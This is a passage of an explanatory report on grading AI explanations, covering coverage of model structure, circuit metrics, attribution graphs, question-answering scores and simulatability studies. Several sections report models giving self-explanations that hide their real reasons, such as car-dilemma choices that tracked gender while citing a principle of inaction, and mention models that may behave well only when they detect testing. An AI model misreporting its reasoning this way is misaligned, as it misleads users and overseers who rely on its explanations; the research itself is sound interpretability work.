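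Halpern and Pearl's more general definition allows an explanation to include information about causes as well as facts. That covers the case of Mr Johansson's asbestos, but Harding and colleagues point out that any facts the explanation cites must still be new to the asker. They also object to condition 3. If two roommates each drank some of Bob's milk and he wants to stop them both, he needs both names, even though either name alone would explain why the carton is emptier. They propose that "because" should require only a true cause, and that the choice of cause should depend on what the listener needs to decide.

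Borner would also let explanations include facts the listener already knows. If a ranger blames a forest fire on lightning and dryness, the answer is no worse if the listener already knew the forest was dry. But if the ranger adds that the owls slept badly last week, the answer becomes baffling, because the owls had nothing to do with the fire.

The necessity and sufficiency scores largely avoid this objection, because neither Mothilal and colleagues nor Chockler and Halpern require the fact to be new. A score can still depend on which contexts the asker considers possible, and the asker's beliefs may be false. Halpern and Pearl note that one can also require the explanation to be true in the actual context. Borner goes further and calls an explanation correct only if the causal model is accurate and the asker has no false beliefs. An auditor of a trained model can leave the applicant's beliefs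 out of the calculation by running the model on real applications. The bank could then give applicants shorter or longer reasons depending on what they already know, while the auditor scores all the reasons on the same cases.

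## How much of a system has been explained

Coverage is the share of a system's parts, and of the ways they combine, that has a checked explanation. An auditor could score every reason a bank gives for its refusals and still not know how the bank's model works. High debt may be necessary for most refusals even though nobody knows which part of the model responds to debt, or what the other parts do.

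### Parts and combinations

Merry and colleagues define coverage by drawing the model as a graph. Each node is an input, an operation or an output, and each arrow shows where a result goes next. Regression formulas, decision trees and neural networks can all be drawn this way. Explaining a piece of the graph means making a claim about what it does and supporting it with evidence that the intended audience accepts.

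For example, one piece might calculate β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, with β₁ greater than zero. The claim would be that it creates a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. The slope, 2β₁(age − 50), is negative before 50 and positive after it, which proves the claim. When a piece is too complicated for such a proof, researchers can remove it or vary it and see what changes. This is weaker evidence, since the piece might behave differently on an input that nobody tried.

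Explaining a model requires claims about how its pieces combine as well as claims about each piece. If one piece gives a risk factor of 2 for age and another gives 3 for blood pressure, the model might add them to get 5 or multiply them to get 6. Merry and colleagues therefore also require a checked claim for each combination. Structural coverage is the share of nodes that have a valid claim, and compositional coverage is the share of necessary combinations that have one. A model is fully explained when both equal 1 and the claims combine into one that covers the model from its inputs to its outputs.

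A node counts as covered only if the claims include every arrow that leaves it. Suppose an input feeds two operations, which both feed an output. Explaining the path through one operation covers that operation and the output, but not the input, which also feeds the other operation. Two of the four nodes are then covered, so structural coverage is 0.50.

### Two regressions and a small network

The regression with five variables passes this test easily. Explaining it takes one claim about what each variable contributes and a sixth claim that the contributions add up. The version with 10,000 variables also has a structural coverage of 1, because claims about single variables are just as easy to write. The model as a whole is harder to explain, because a claim that all 10,000 contributions add up is little use to readers unless the variables fall into natural groups.

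Merry and colleagues describe this as a failure of compositional coverage, but they concede that the single claim about all 10,000 variables is formally valid. Counting valid claims would therefore give both regressions the full score. The large one fails only because an explanation must also be understandable to its audience, which counting claims does not measure.

A small dense network fails for a different reason. Merry and colleagues describe one with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons each and 1 output, which gives it 37 nodes and 336 connections. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so the design doesn't show where one part ends and another begins. The connections form 2³³⁶ possible sets, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹, and most of these sets have no function that anyone could describe.

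The size of that number proves little by itself, because the 10,000-variable regression has far more possible sets of connections and its parts are easy to find. The real obstacle is the lack of boundaries, though training might still create parts that the design doesn't show. A model that fails the test may therefore still be explainable.

### A heart-risk model explained in full

Merry and colleagues tried the whole procedure on PREDICT, the New Zealand heart-disease model with 12 predictors and 3 interactions. The model calculates a person's risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years as

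risk = 1 − *S*^exp(η)

*S* is the chance of avoiding such an event for someone with average age, blood pressure and cholesterol and no additional risk factors. It is 0.9832 for women and 0.9748 for men. η is the sum of the contributions from the person's characteristics. For a woman with this profile, η is zero, so her risk is about 1.7%. Smoking multiplies the rate of events by 1.86 for women, which would raise her risk to about 3.1%.

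The explanation consists of 12 claims about single predictors, 4 about groups of predictors and 1 about the whole model. The groups are demographics, biological measurements, smoking and existing conditions, and medication. The claim about the whole model is that it adds the contributions of the four groups and uses the formula to convert the total into a risk. Merry and colleagues report structural and compositional coverage of 1.

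The final claim is simple because the interactions are described in the claims about single predictors. For example, the claim about blood pressure includes the fact that high blood pressure raises relative risk less at older ages. Someone who read only the final claim might wrongly assume that each group contributes independently of the others.

Some of the claims also don't match the evidence printed beside them. According to one, former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the model's figures are 9% for women and 8% for men. According to another, diabetes roughly doubles the risk at age 40 and multiplies it by about 1.4 at age 70, but the paper's coefficients imply factors of about 2.5 and 1.3 for women.

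Merry and colleagues drafted the explanation with an AI tool and checked it by hand, but these errors survived. A coverage score of 1 therefore means only that every part has a claim that somebody accepted, and some of those claims may be wrong. But the format made the errors easy to find, because each claim comes with the numbers that should support it.

PREDICT also shows why Merry and colleagues warn against quoting a bare percentage explained. They say the percentage could be the share of the structure that has an explanation, or the share of the variation in results that the explained part produces. But it is hard to know beforehand which share matters most. If someone had explained every predictor except age, they would have explained 11 of the 12, or 92%. Yet removing age cuts the share of variation the model accounts for from 0.30 to 0.08, so the one unexplained predictor would be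 the most important.

### Finding the parts that do a task

Nobody has explained every part of a large language model and checked the explanations. Researchers often choose one task instead and look for the subset of parts that performs it, called a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the three usual criteria for judging a circuit. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the whole model's behaviour on the task, complete if it includes every part the model uses for the task, and minimal if it is as small as possible while staying faithful. Faithfulness has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the field, because a faithful circuit could produce the behaviour in a different way from the whole model.

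Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, turned the first two criteria into numbers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, unfinished sentences such as "The parents", after which it should prefer "are" to "is". They measured this preference, *m*, as the gap between the model's raw scores for the two verbs. To test a circuit, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activity. To test what remained without the circuit, they fixed the neurons inside it. The scores are

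faithfulness = (*m*(circuit alone) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

completeness = (*m*(everything else) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

where "nothing" means that all the candidate neurons are fixed at their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, since none of the ability should survive without it. Suppose the whole model prefers "are" by 4 points, and by 1 point with every neuron fixed. A circuit that gives 3.7 points alone and leaves 1.3 when removed has a faithfulness of 0.9 and a completeness of 0.1.

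About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both. That is very few for a model with 8 billion weights, but the task is also small. The attention layers, which move information between words, also kept running as usual, so the scores did not depend on the neurons alone.

Other tasks need more parts. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) looked for the attention heads (the units that make up attention layers) that let language models use labelled examples in a prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right label. A circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model, while a random set of heads did far worse.

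An explanation should match the model's performance rather than exceed it. According to *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, the original definition of faithfulness required the difference between the circuit's performance and the model's to be small in either direction. The circuit's better performance suggests that some of the omitted heads normally push the model away from the right label, in which case an account of the model's behaviour should include them.

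Which circuit counts as minimal depends on how much faithfulness the researchers require. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models distinguish living things from objects, used the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. A stricter threshold could have given a larger circuit for the same behaviour.

### Why a good circuit score can mislead

A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit can do a task, but not that the intact model relies on it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that other parts may compensate when researchers remove the circuit, and adds a score for how much damage its removal does. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found that such backup paths often behave like a logical "or", in which either path is enough. Removing one path changes nothing, so a search that tests parts one at a time can miss both.

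In removal tests, a model's failure without a circuit is poor evidence that researchers have found the right circuit, because many incomplete sets of parts perform badly. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that the parts left after removing a circuit performed badly whichever method had chosen the circuit, even though some of the circuits were much better than others.

The result can also depend on which connections the test keeps. Most studies keep every connection that leaves the chosen parts, including ones the researchers never identified. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that this can make a circuit look better than it is, and that keeping only the identified connections is a stricter test.

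A score may also apply only to the sentences used to find the circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits in GPT-2 for working out which person in a sentence receives something. One circuit, found using sentences with extra filler text, scored 0.18 on such sentences, 0.33 on plain sentences about two people and −0.18 on sentences about three people. All three scores are low, but the change of sign is more worrying because it shows that a score for one type of sentence may not hold for another.

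### The share of an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) start from a single prompt instead of a task. Their method revealed how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They train a stand-in network for some of the model's layers, then draw an attribution graph of how its features influence one another and the output. The stand-in never matches the model exactly, so the graph also includes error nodes for whatever the features miss.

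*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores for how much the features account for. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or from the words of the prompt rather than from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. Replacement is the share of paths from the prompt to the output that run entirely through features. Higher completeness is better here, unlike the completeness score for circuits, which should be near 0.

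For one representative prompt given to a small 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. An older design, which used a separate stand-in for each layer, scored 0.78 for completeness but only 0.37 for replacement. Its replacement score was probably lower because small omissions multiply along a path, and the older design produces longer paths. If features account for 80% of every step, they account for 64% of two steps in a row and 51% of three. In another example, paths averaged 3.7 steps with the older design and 2.3 with the newer one.

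Even a graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes. This makes the graph readable but lowers its completeness, as their figures for a prompt that involves an acronym show:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the model's behaviour has been explained. The graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. A feature also counts towards the score even if nobody understands it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes stricter versions of both scores, which count only the features that an analyst has put into groups. These are closer to what Merry and colleagues mean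 by coverage, though labelling a group doesn't test whether the label is correct.

The graph also includes corrections that make its output match the model's exactly. Without them, the stand-in chose the same next word or word fragment as the model for only 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the model was wrong or very confident, so the figure might be higher for ordinary text. When they changed features in the graph and made the corresponding changes in the model, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. Ameisen and colleagues say it is difficult to reduce the quality of these graphs to one number.

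### Dividing up a model's weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that a stand-in calculates differently from the model, which makes it hard to relate the stand-in's features to the model's weights. They instead divided the weights themselves into parts. Their model is tiny by current standards, with four layers and 67 million weights. They divided only the roughly 28 million weights in the layers, leaving out the tables that convert words to numbers and back. The division has about 10,000 parts, of which on average 205, or 2%, matter for a given word or word fragment.

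To test the division, researchers ran the model with different parts switched on. For each setup, they reported how far through its original training the model had been when it performed equally well.

| Parts switched on | Prediction error | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important parts, and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
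| Only the important parts | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

The two right-hand columns describe the same results but give very different impressions. In the worst case, prediction error rises by only about 11%, but that makes the model only as good as it was after 8% of its training. Models improve quickly at first and slowly later, so a small increase in error can undo most of the apparent progress. Both figures are accurate, but a developer advertising an explainable system could quote the first, while a critic could quote the second.

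The researchers also searched for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant parts. After 20 search steps, the model's text still made some sense, but by 160 steps its predictions had almost no relation to the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good division must survive every such attack, but the result supports Merry and colleagues' demand for claims about combinations, because parts that seem unimportant separately can matter together.

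Even after a perfect division into parts, Merry and colleagues' test would still require someone to write and check about 10,000 claims about what the parts do, and more about how they combine. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

### Counting the questions a text answers

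Most people affected by a model get a written explanation of it, not a graph, and one way to judge that explanation is by how many of their questions it answers. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) proposes a score for this, the Degree of Explainability (DoX). It draws on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's view that to explain something is to answer questions about it with the intention of producing understanding.

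Their program calculates the score in four steps:

1. List the aspects of the subject that need explaining, such as "angina" and "stroke" for heart disease.
2. Turn each aspect into basic questions, such as why, how, what for, who and when.
3. Split the text into short statements and discard those that repeat one another.
4. Use a language model to rate how well each statement fits each question, and add up the ratings that are high enough.

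The average DoX is this total divided by the number of aspects and the number of types of question:

average DoX = Σ *p*(*d*, *q*, *a*) / (|*A*| × |*Q*|)

where *p* is the rating of statement *d* as an answer to question *q* about aspect *a*, |*A*| is the number of aspects and |*Q*| is the number of types of question. In Sovrano and Vitali's example, the aspects are heart, stroke, vessel, disease, angina and symptom. A sentence that attributes angina to a shortage of oxygen in part of the heart scores 0.29. It does best on questions about causes, at 0.57 for "why" and "how", and scores zero for "who" and "when". A sentence about getting an article published scores zero for everything.

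Sovrano and Vitali checked the score against two user studies with 192 participants. In one, 103 people used a program that refused a loan application and explained which factors would have changed the result. About half of them could also open explanations drawn from 58 web pages, most of them about credit scores. In the other, 89 students used a program that predicted heart disease, and some had material from 103 web pages, presented in one of three ways. All the participants then took a multiple-choice quiz.

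The extra material raised the average DoX from 1.19 to 18.75 for the loan program and from 0.21 to 21.59 for the heart program. People who had this material did better on the questions that the basic explanation couldn't answer. The difference was statistically significant in both studies (*p* = 0.007 for loans, and between 0.0002 and 0.02 for the three presentations about heart disease).

This support is limited because the comparison used only questions whose answers were missing from the basic version. It mainly shows that people answer better when they have the answers. Each study also compared only two levels of DoX, one many times as high as the other, so neither can show whether a small increase helps.

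Many of the quiz questions weren't about the model. One asked for an example of a "hard inquiry", a type of credit check. An applicant may well need to know this, but the answer doesn't explain how the network reached its decision. A text can therefore have a high DoX and cover almost none of the mechanism. It's also possible that a full set of claims about a network's neurons might not answer the applicant's questions.

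The scale is also hard to interpret. DoX has no maximum, because nobody can say how many relevant statements a text might contain, so a score of 18.75 can't be converted to a percentage. The same loan material scored 12.86 when a different language model did the rating. Sovrano and Vitali found that both language models ranked the explanations in the same order, so DoX is more useful for comparing two texts than for setting a legal minimum.

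The most serious objection is that a text can answer many questions falsely. The abstract of the published version, *An objective metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2023), refers to the number of questions that information can "correctly answer", but the program never checks whether an answer is correct. If the sentence about angina blamed too much oxygen instead of too little, it would probably score about the same, because it would still look like an answer to "why". Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that DoX assumes the text is true and say that people should use it alongside a measure of correctness. Without one, a bank that had refused an applicant because of a postcode could raise its score by adding a detailed but false account of how its model weighs income.

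## Grading an explanation by what it lets an observer predict

Simulatability is how well an observer who has an explanation of a system can predict the system's behaviour on related inputs. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant, and the bank says the only problem was an income of £30,000. Someone who believes this should expect the model to approve an otherwise identical applicant who earns £60,000. If the model refuses that applicant too, the explanation was wrong.

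The observer can be a person or another AI model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both. Researchers now often use models because studies with people are expensive and hard to run on a large scale.

### Accuracy with and without the explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) requires an explanation to be general, so that a reader can infer what the model would do with other inputs, and precise, so that those inferences are right. "The application did not meet our criteria" is not general, because a reader cannot infer from it how the model would treat other applicants. "The model refuses everyone who earns less than £40,000" is general, but it is imprecise if the model approves many such people.

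High accuracy can also have nothing to do with the explanation. If a bank refuses 90% of applicants, an observer who always predicts a refusal will be right 90% of the time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare two predictions. For the first, the observer sees the original case, the model's answer to it and a new case. For the second, the observer also sees the model's explanation of its original answer. They take their basic measure from Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*:

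simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

An observer who is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79. The gain is 0.09 and the largest possible gain is 0.30, so the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A score of 1 means the observer got every prediction right with the explanation, 0 means the explanation left accuracy unchanged, and a negative score means it lowered accuracy.

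When accuracy starts at 0.90, the same rise of 0.09 gives a normalised gain of 0.90. At that starting level, an error of 0.01 in measured accuracy can change the normalised gain by about 0.10. Mayne and colleagues warn that the measure becomes unstable when observers do very well without explanations.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on seven datasets. Six of the datasets contain records about people, and the model has to predict, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave soon. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. For the first six, they paired real records that differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset. Five models, four of them also among the 18, acted as observers.

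In one pair, GPT-5.2 predicted that a saleswoman would leave her job soon, and its explanation gave her short time at the company (under three years) as the strongest reason. The second record described a similar woman who had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. All five predictors used the explanation to infer correctly that GPT-5.2 would predict that the second woman would stay.

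On average, explanations improved the predictions for every model, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. The first two rows of the table show the lowest and highest results.

| Model that explained itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
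| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |

A small model scored highest, and the commercial models' scores showed no clear relationship with size. Within the Qwen 3 family, however, larger models did better. Kalyvas and colleagues found a stronger effect of size when models had to edit a text to change their own answer. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. The two tests require different abilities, since a model can name the factors that affect its answer without being able to work out how far they must change to produce a different one.

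The results also varied by subject. The average normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so the predictors did worse with its explanations than without them.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers the same question differently each time is hard to predict even with a perfect explanation. Mayne and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by running two models repeatedly. They calculated that an observer who knew each model's most common answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Each model's explanations achieved only about 35%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

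For the Qwen models, the researchers also tested the private reasoning that preceded the answer. It helped predictors less than the explanation written for the user, even though it was on average more than five times as long. Young found that models acknowledge planted hints much more often in their reasoning traces than in their final answers. Both results can be true because a long trace may contain more of the causes but make it harder for a reader to tell which ones mattered.

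### A principle that failed when the genders changed

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The figure probably overstates how often explanations cause errors, because it includes any cases the predictors would have gotten wrong without the explanation.

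The clearest example is a dilemma in which a car's brakes fail. If the car continues straight, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the number of deaths was the same either way and that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people. The researchers then put the women in the car and the men on the crossing. A model that followed the stated principle would continue again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

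GPT-5.2 chose the outcome in which the men die both times. A preference for sparing women would fit both decisions, but the model's explanation didn't mention gender. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and also defended the first with a principle of inaction. Each model answered each version only once, so the reversal could be due to chance, though this is less likely when two models do the same thing.

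In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 and gave her executive job as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a divorced black woman with the same job, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. But the income data as a whole do not suggest that models systematically hid social bias. Highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed between the two records, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the factors most relevant to the task.

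### Why a model misread a function

Records with a dozen labelled features are much tidier than most conversations with a chatbot. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, described a way to study unexpected behaviour in real use. Most of their prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The method has four steps:

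1. Run a model 30 times on each prompt.
2. Have a second model read the responses and flag any unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. Have an investigator model edit the prompt in several ways, run each version 30 times and record how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a judge model check whether these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script with a function called randomNum. The function takes two numbers, which the script calls "max" and "min". It multiplies a random fraction by the first, rounds down and adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said that it returns 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The investigator tried several edits:

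| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename only "max" | about 17% |
| Rename only "min" | about 7% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | about 57% |
| Add a comment that says what each number does | about 73% |
| Remove the rest of the script | about 93% |

The names "max" and "min" together suggest the limits of a range, and Gemma seems to have relied on that suggestion instead of the arithmetic. With this explanation, an observer can correctly predict that "upper" and "lower" will also cause errors and that the rest of the script won't matter. Someone who knew only that Gemma had made a mistake would have little reason to expect either result.

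Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to write claims for predictors to judge. Each claim stated that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points, counted it as false if the change was 15 points or less, and left out results in between. Under this rule, the claim about renaming both numbers is true, and a claim about removing the rest of the script would be false. Asking Gemma to look for bugs reduced the errors by 44 points, to 43%, so that experiment could not be used for a claim.

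The false claims were hard to spot because each concerned an edit the investigator had thought worth testing. The researchers also removed claims that depended on vague causes, on several changes at once or on effects that didn't recur when they repeated the edit. For example, a small rewording might change a character's name from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. These filters reduced the claims about Gemma from 4,433 to 1,294. The filtered test therefore provides little evidence about behaviour whose cause nobody can state, but the main findings were the same without the filters.

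### Three tools that did not help

The researchers then asked whether looking inside a model makes its behaviour easier to predict. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true. It did this with the transcript alone and with each of three tools that read activations, the numbers a model's neurons produce as they process text. An activation oracle, which is another model, answers questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder turns activations into a written description, and a sparse autoencoder turns them into a list of labelled features.

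Each score below is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

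None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them clearly lowered Gemini's. The tools also didn't improve Claude Opus 4.8's score when it predicted the behaviour of a second model, Qwen3-8B. More tool calls didn't help, and neither did an overnight attempt by another AI model to find better prompts and settings.

The predictors did use what they read. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the settings of an unrelated tool described in the prompt. With the transcript alone, the predictor correctly judged that the setting mattered. But the autoencoder's descriptions were about naming famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor that read them concluded that changing the setting would make no difference.

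In other cases the tools helped on some claims but hurt about as much on others. The autoencoder made Claude Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. The model's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies of behaviour that researchers had deliberately implanted. For example, a model trained to keep a word secret may represent that word internally when it appears nowhere in the conversation, so a tool can reveal something a reader couldn't know. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, and the predictor needs information about which part caused it. The autoencoder's output stated that connection for only 0.6% of the true claims. Current tools may be poor at finding such connections, or activations may not contain enough information about them.

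The models' own explanations didn't help either, unless the researchers had trained the models for the task, and even then the explanations helped only the weaker predictors. This seems to contradict Mayne and colleagues' results, but Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference. A model explaining a decision about a patient can go through a short list of features, whereas one explaining a strange mistake in a long conversation has to find the cause first, and its predictors can already learn a lot from the transcript.

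### Choosing the cases and the predictor

Simulatability depends heavily on which nearby cases the researchers choose. If a case differs too much from the original, predicting the answer may require facts that the explanation was never meant to include. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. An observer must then predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation shows that the model compares weights, but not what it believes a dollar bill weighs.

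Artificial cases can also be impossible or very unlikely. When Mayne and colleagues tried an existing method that changes one feature at a time, it turned a junior employee into an executive without raising a very low salary. They avoided this by using real records, and allowed two features to differ so that the test could detect some interactions between features. In a separate experiment with Qwen 3 32B, the normalised gain fell steadily as they allowed more features to differ, up to five.

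They leave the choice of cases to whoever runs the test, but say that the validity of the result depends on it. A bank could therefore get a good score by testing only applicants who differ only in income, even if its explanations never mentioned that the model also reacts to postcodes. Using real records doesn't fully solve the problem, because a harmful combination of features may be too rare to appear in them. An auditor should therefore choose some of the cases, and the bank should report the score with a description of all of them.

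The score also depends on the predictor. Explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of about 34%. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate both without explanations (79.4%) and with them (84.2%), but its normalised gain was only about 23%. The five predictors still ranked the 18 models similarly, so the measure is better for comparing models than for setting a fixed standard.

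Even the ranking of models can change if the observer starts with different information. Qwen 3 0.6B had the lowest score in the main test, but it had the largest gain in its family when predictors started with only the new case and not the model's original answer. The model gave almost the same answer to everything, so seeing one answer was enough to predict most of the others.

### When the explanation teaches the subject

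An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answer by providing information about the task instead of the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked a predictor how a model would answer a second question about a passage it had already read. One question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the predictor first guessed that the model would answer 1890. The model's reasoning included a fact that any careful reader could have found in the passage, which mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. Given that reasoning, the predictor correctly expected the model to give no answer.

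Hong and Roth gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 8B raised the predictor's accuracy by 24.0 percentage points on Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other models' answers. About three quarters of the improvement was therefore not specific to Llama.

Predictors may also ignore the explanation and solve the task themselves. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that sort texts into categories, such as biographies by profession. On several datasets, predictors given only the task and the category names matched the model's answers more than 70% of the time. The researchers had chosen cases so that the model was wrong in half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct category would therefore have scored 50%, and to reach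 70%, it had to give the same wrong answer as the model in at least 40% of the cases the model got wrong.

The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference to the predictors' scores. In a test on the occupations dentist, physician and surgeon, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

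Hiding the names of the categories creates another problem. If "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", an explanation that only reveals that Class 0 means surgeon gets an excellent score, although it gives no information about how the model decides. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation in every test, to detect when an explanation can score well without showing how the model decides. They also recommend using difficult or unfamiliar tasks and including many of the model's mistakes. Their predictors had at most 15 billion weights and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

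Mayne and colleagues answer this objection mainly by subtracting the predictor's accuracy without an explanation, which removes the effect of whatever the predictor already knew. This subtraction doesn't remove the effect of general knowledge that the explanation itself supplies, and in their study, explanations from other models produced most of the same gain in accuracy.

Part of the gain also came from fewer false predictions that the model would change its answer. In cases where the model kept its answer, predictors expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Mayne and colleagues count this reduction as a benefit, which is reasonable if the explanation shows why the new case is no different. But a confident defence of the original answer might have a similar effect even if it gave the wrong reasons.

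### Right predictions from a false mechanism

An explanation can support good predictions and still be wrong about how the model works. Someone who believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by carrying the 1 will predict many of its sums correctly. Only sums where carrying and the model's actual method give different answers could expose the error, and an observer who doesn't know the actual method may not know which sums to test.

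Karvonen and colleagues accept this limit by defining an explanation as an experimentally testable claim about a model's behaviour, rather than an account of its internal computation. Mayne and colleagues go further and use predictive value as the test of faithfulness. But the schoolbook account of addition would often pass that test, so it seems better to report simulatability as a separate grade. Hong and Roth similarly say that an explanation may improve predictions and still be unfaithful to the model's algorithm.

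The method also can't properly grade an honest statement of uncertainty. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 said it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to choose. If that was true, no observer could reliably predict its next choice, and a single answer to the next case can't show whether the explanation was right. Mayne and colleagues suggest running both the model and the predictor many times and comparing how often the two give each answer.

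Another objection is that anyone who can run these tests can also run the model on the new case, so they don't need an explanation to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues agree that success on their test has no direct use. They intend it as practice for questions that nobody can settle by editing a prompt, such as whether a model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested without saying so. If a tool fails on questions with known answers, there is less reason to trust it on these harder ones. The objection is also weaker for a refused loan applicant, who usually can't rerun the bank's model and has to judge from the explanation alone whether a higher income would be enough next time.

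## Explaining what a system has learned

If a bank's model refuses an applicant because of their postcode, the bank may want to know whether the model generally treats applicants from that postcode badly and, if so, what in its training led to this. A model that can use language might describe the learned tendency itself ("I tend to refuse people from this postcode") or explain where it came from ("I do it because your loan officers did"). The bank can check the description by sending the model more applications, but to check the explanation it would have to retrain the model without the loan officers' decisions.

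### Tendencies that nobody described to the model

Betley and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can describe a tendency it has learned only from examples. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour, such as risky choices, that never described the model as risk-seeking. The models could then report the tendency with significant accuracy, even with no examples in the prompt.

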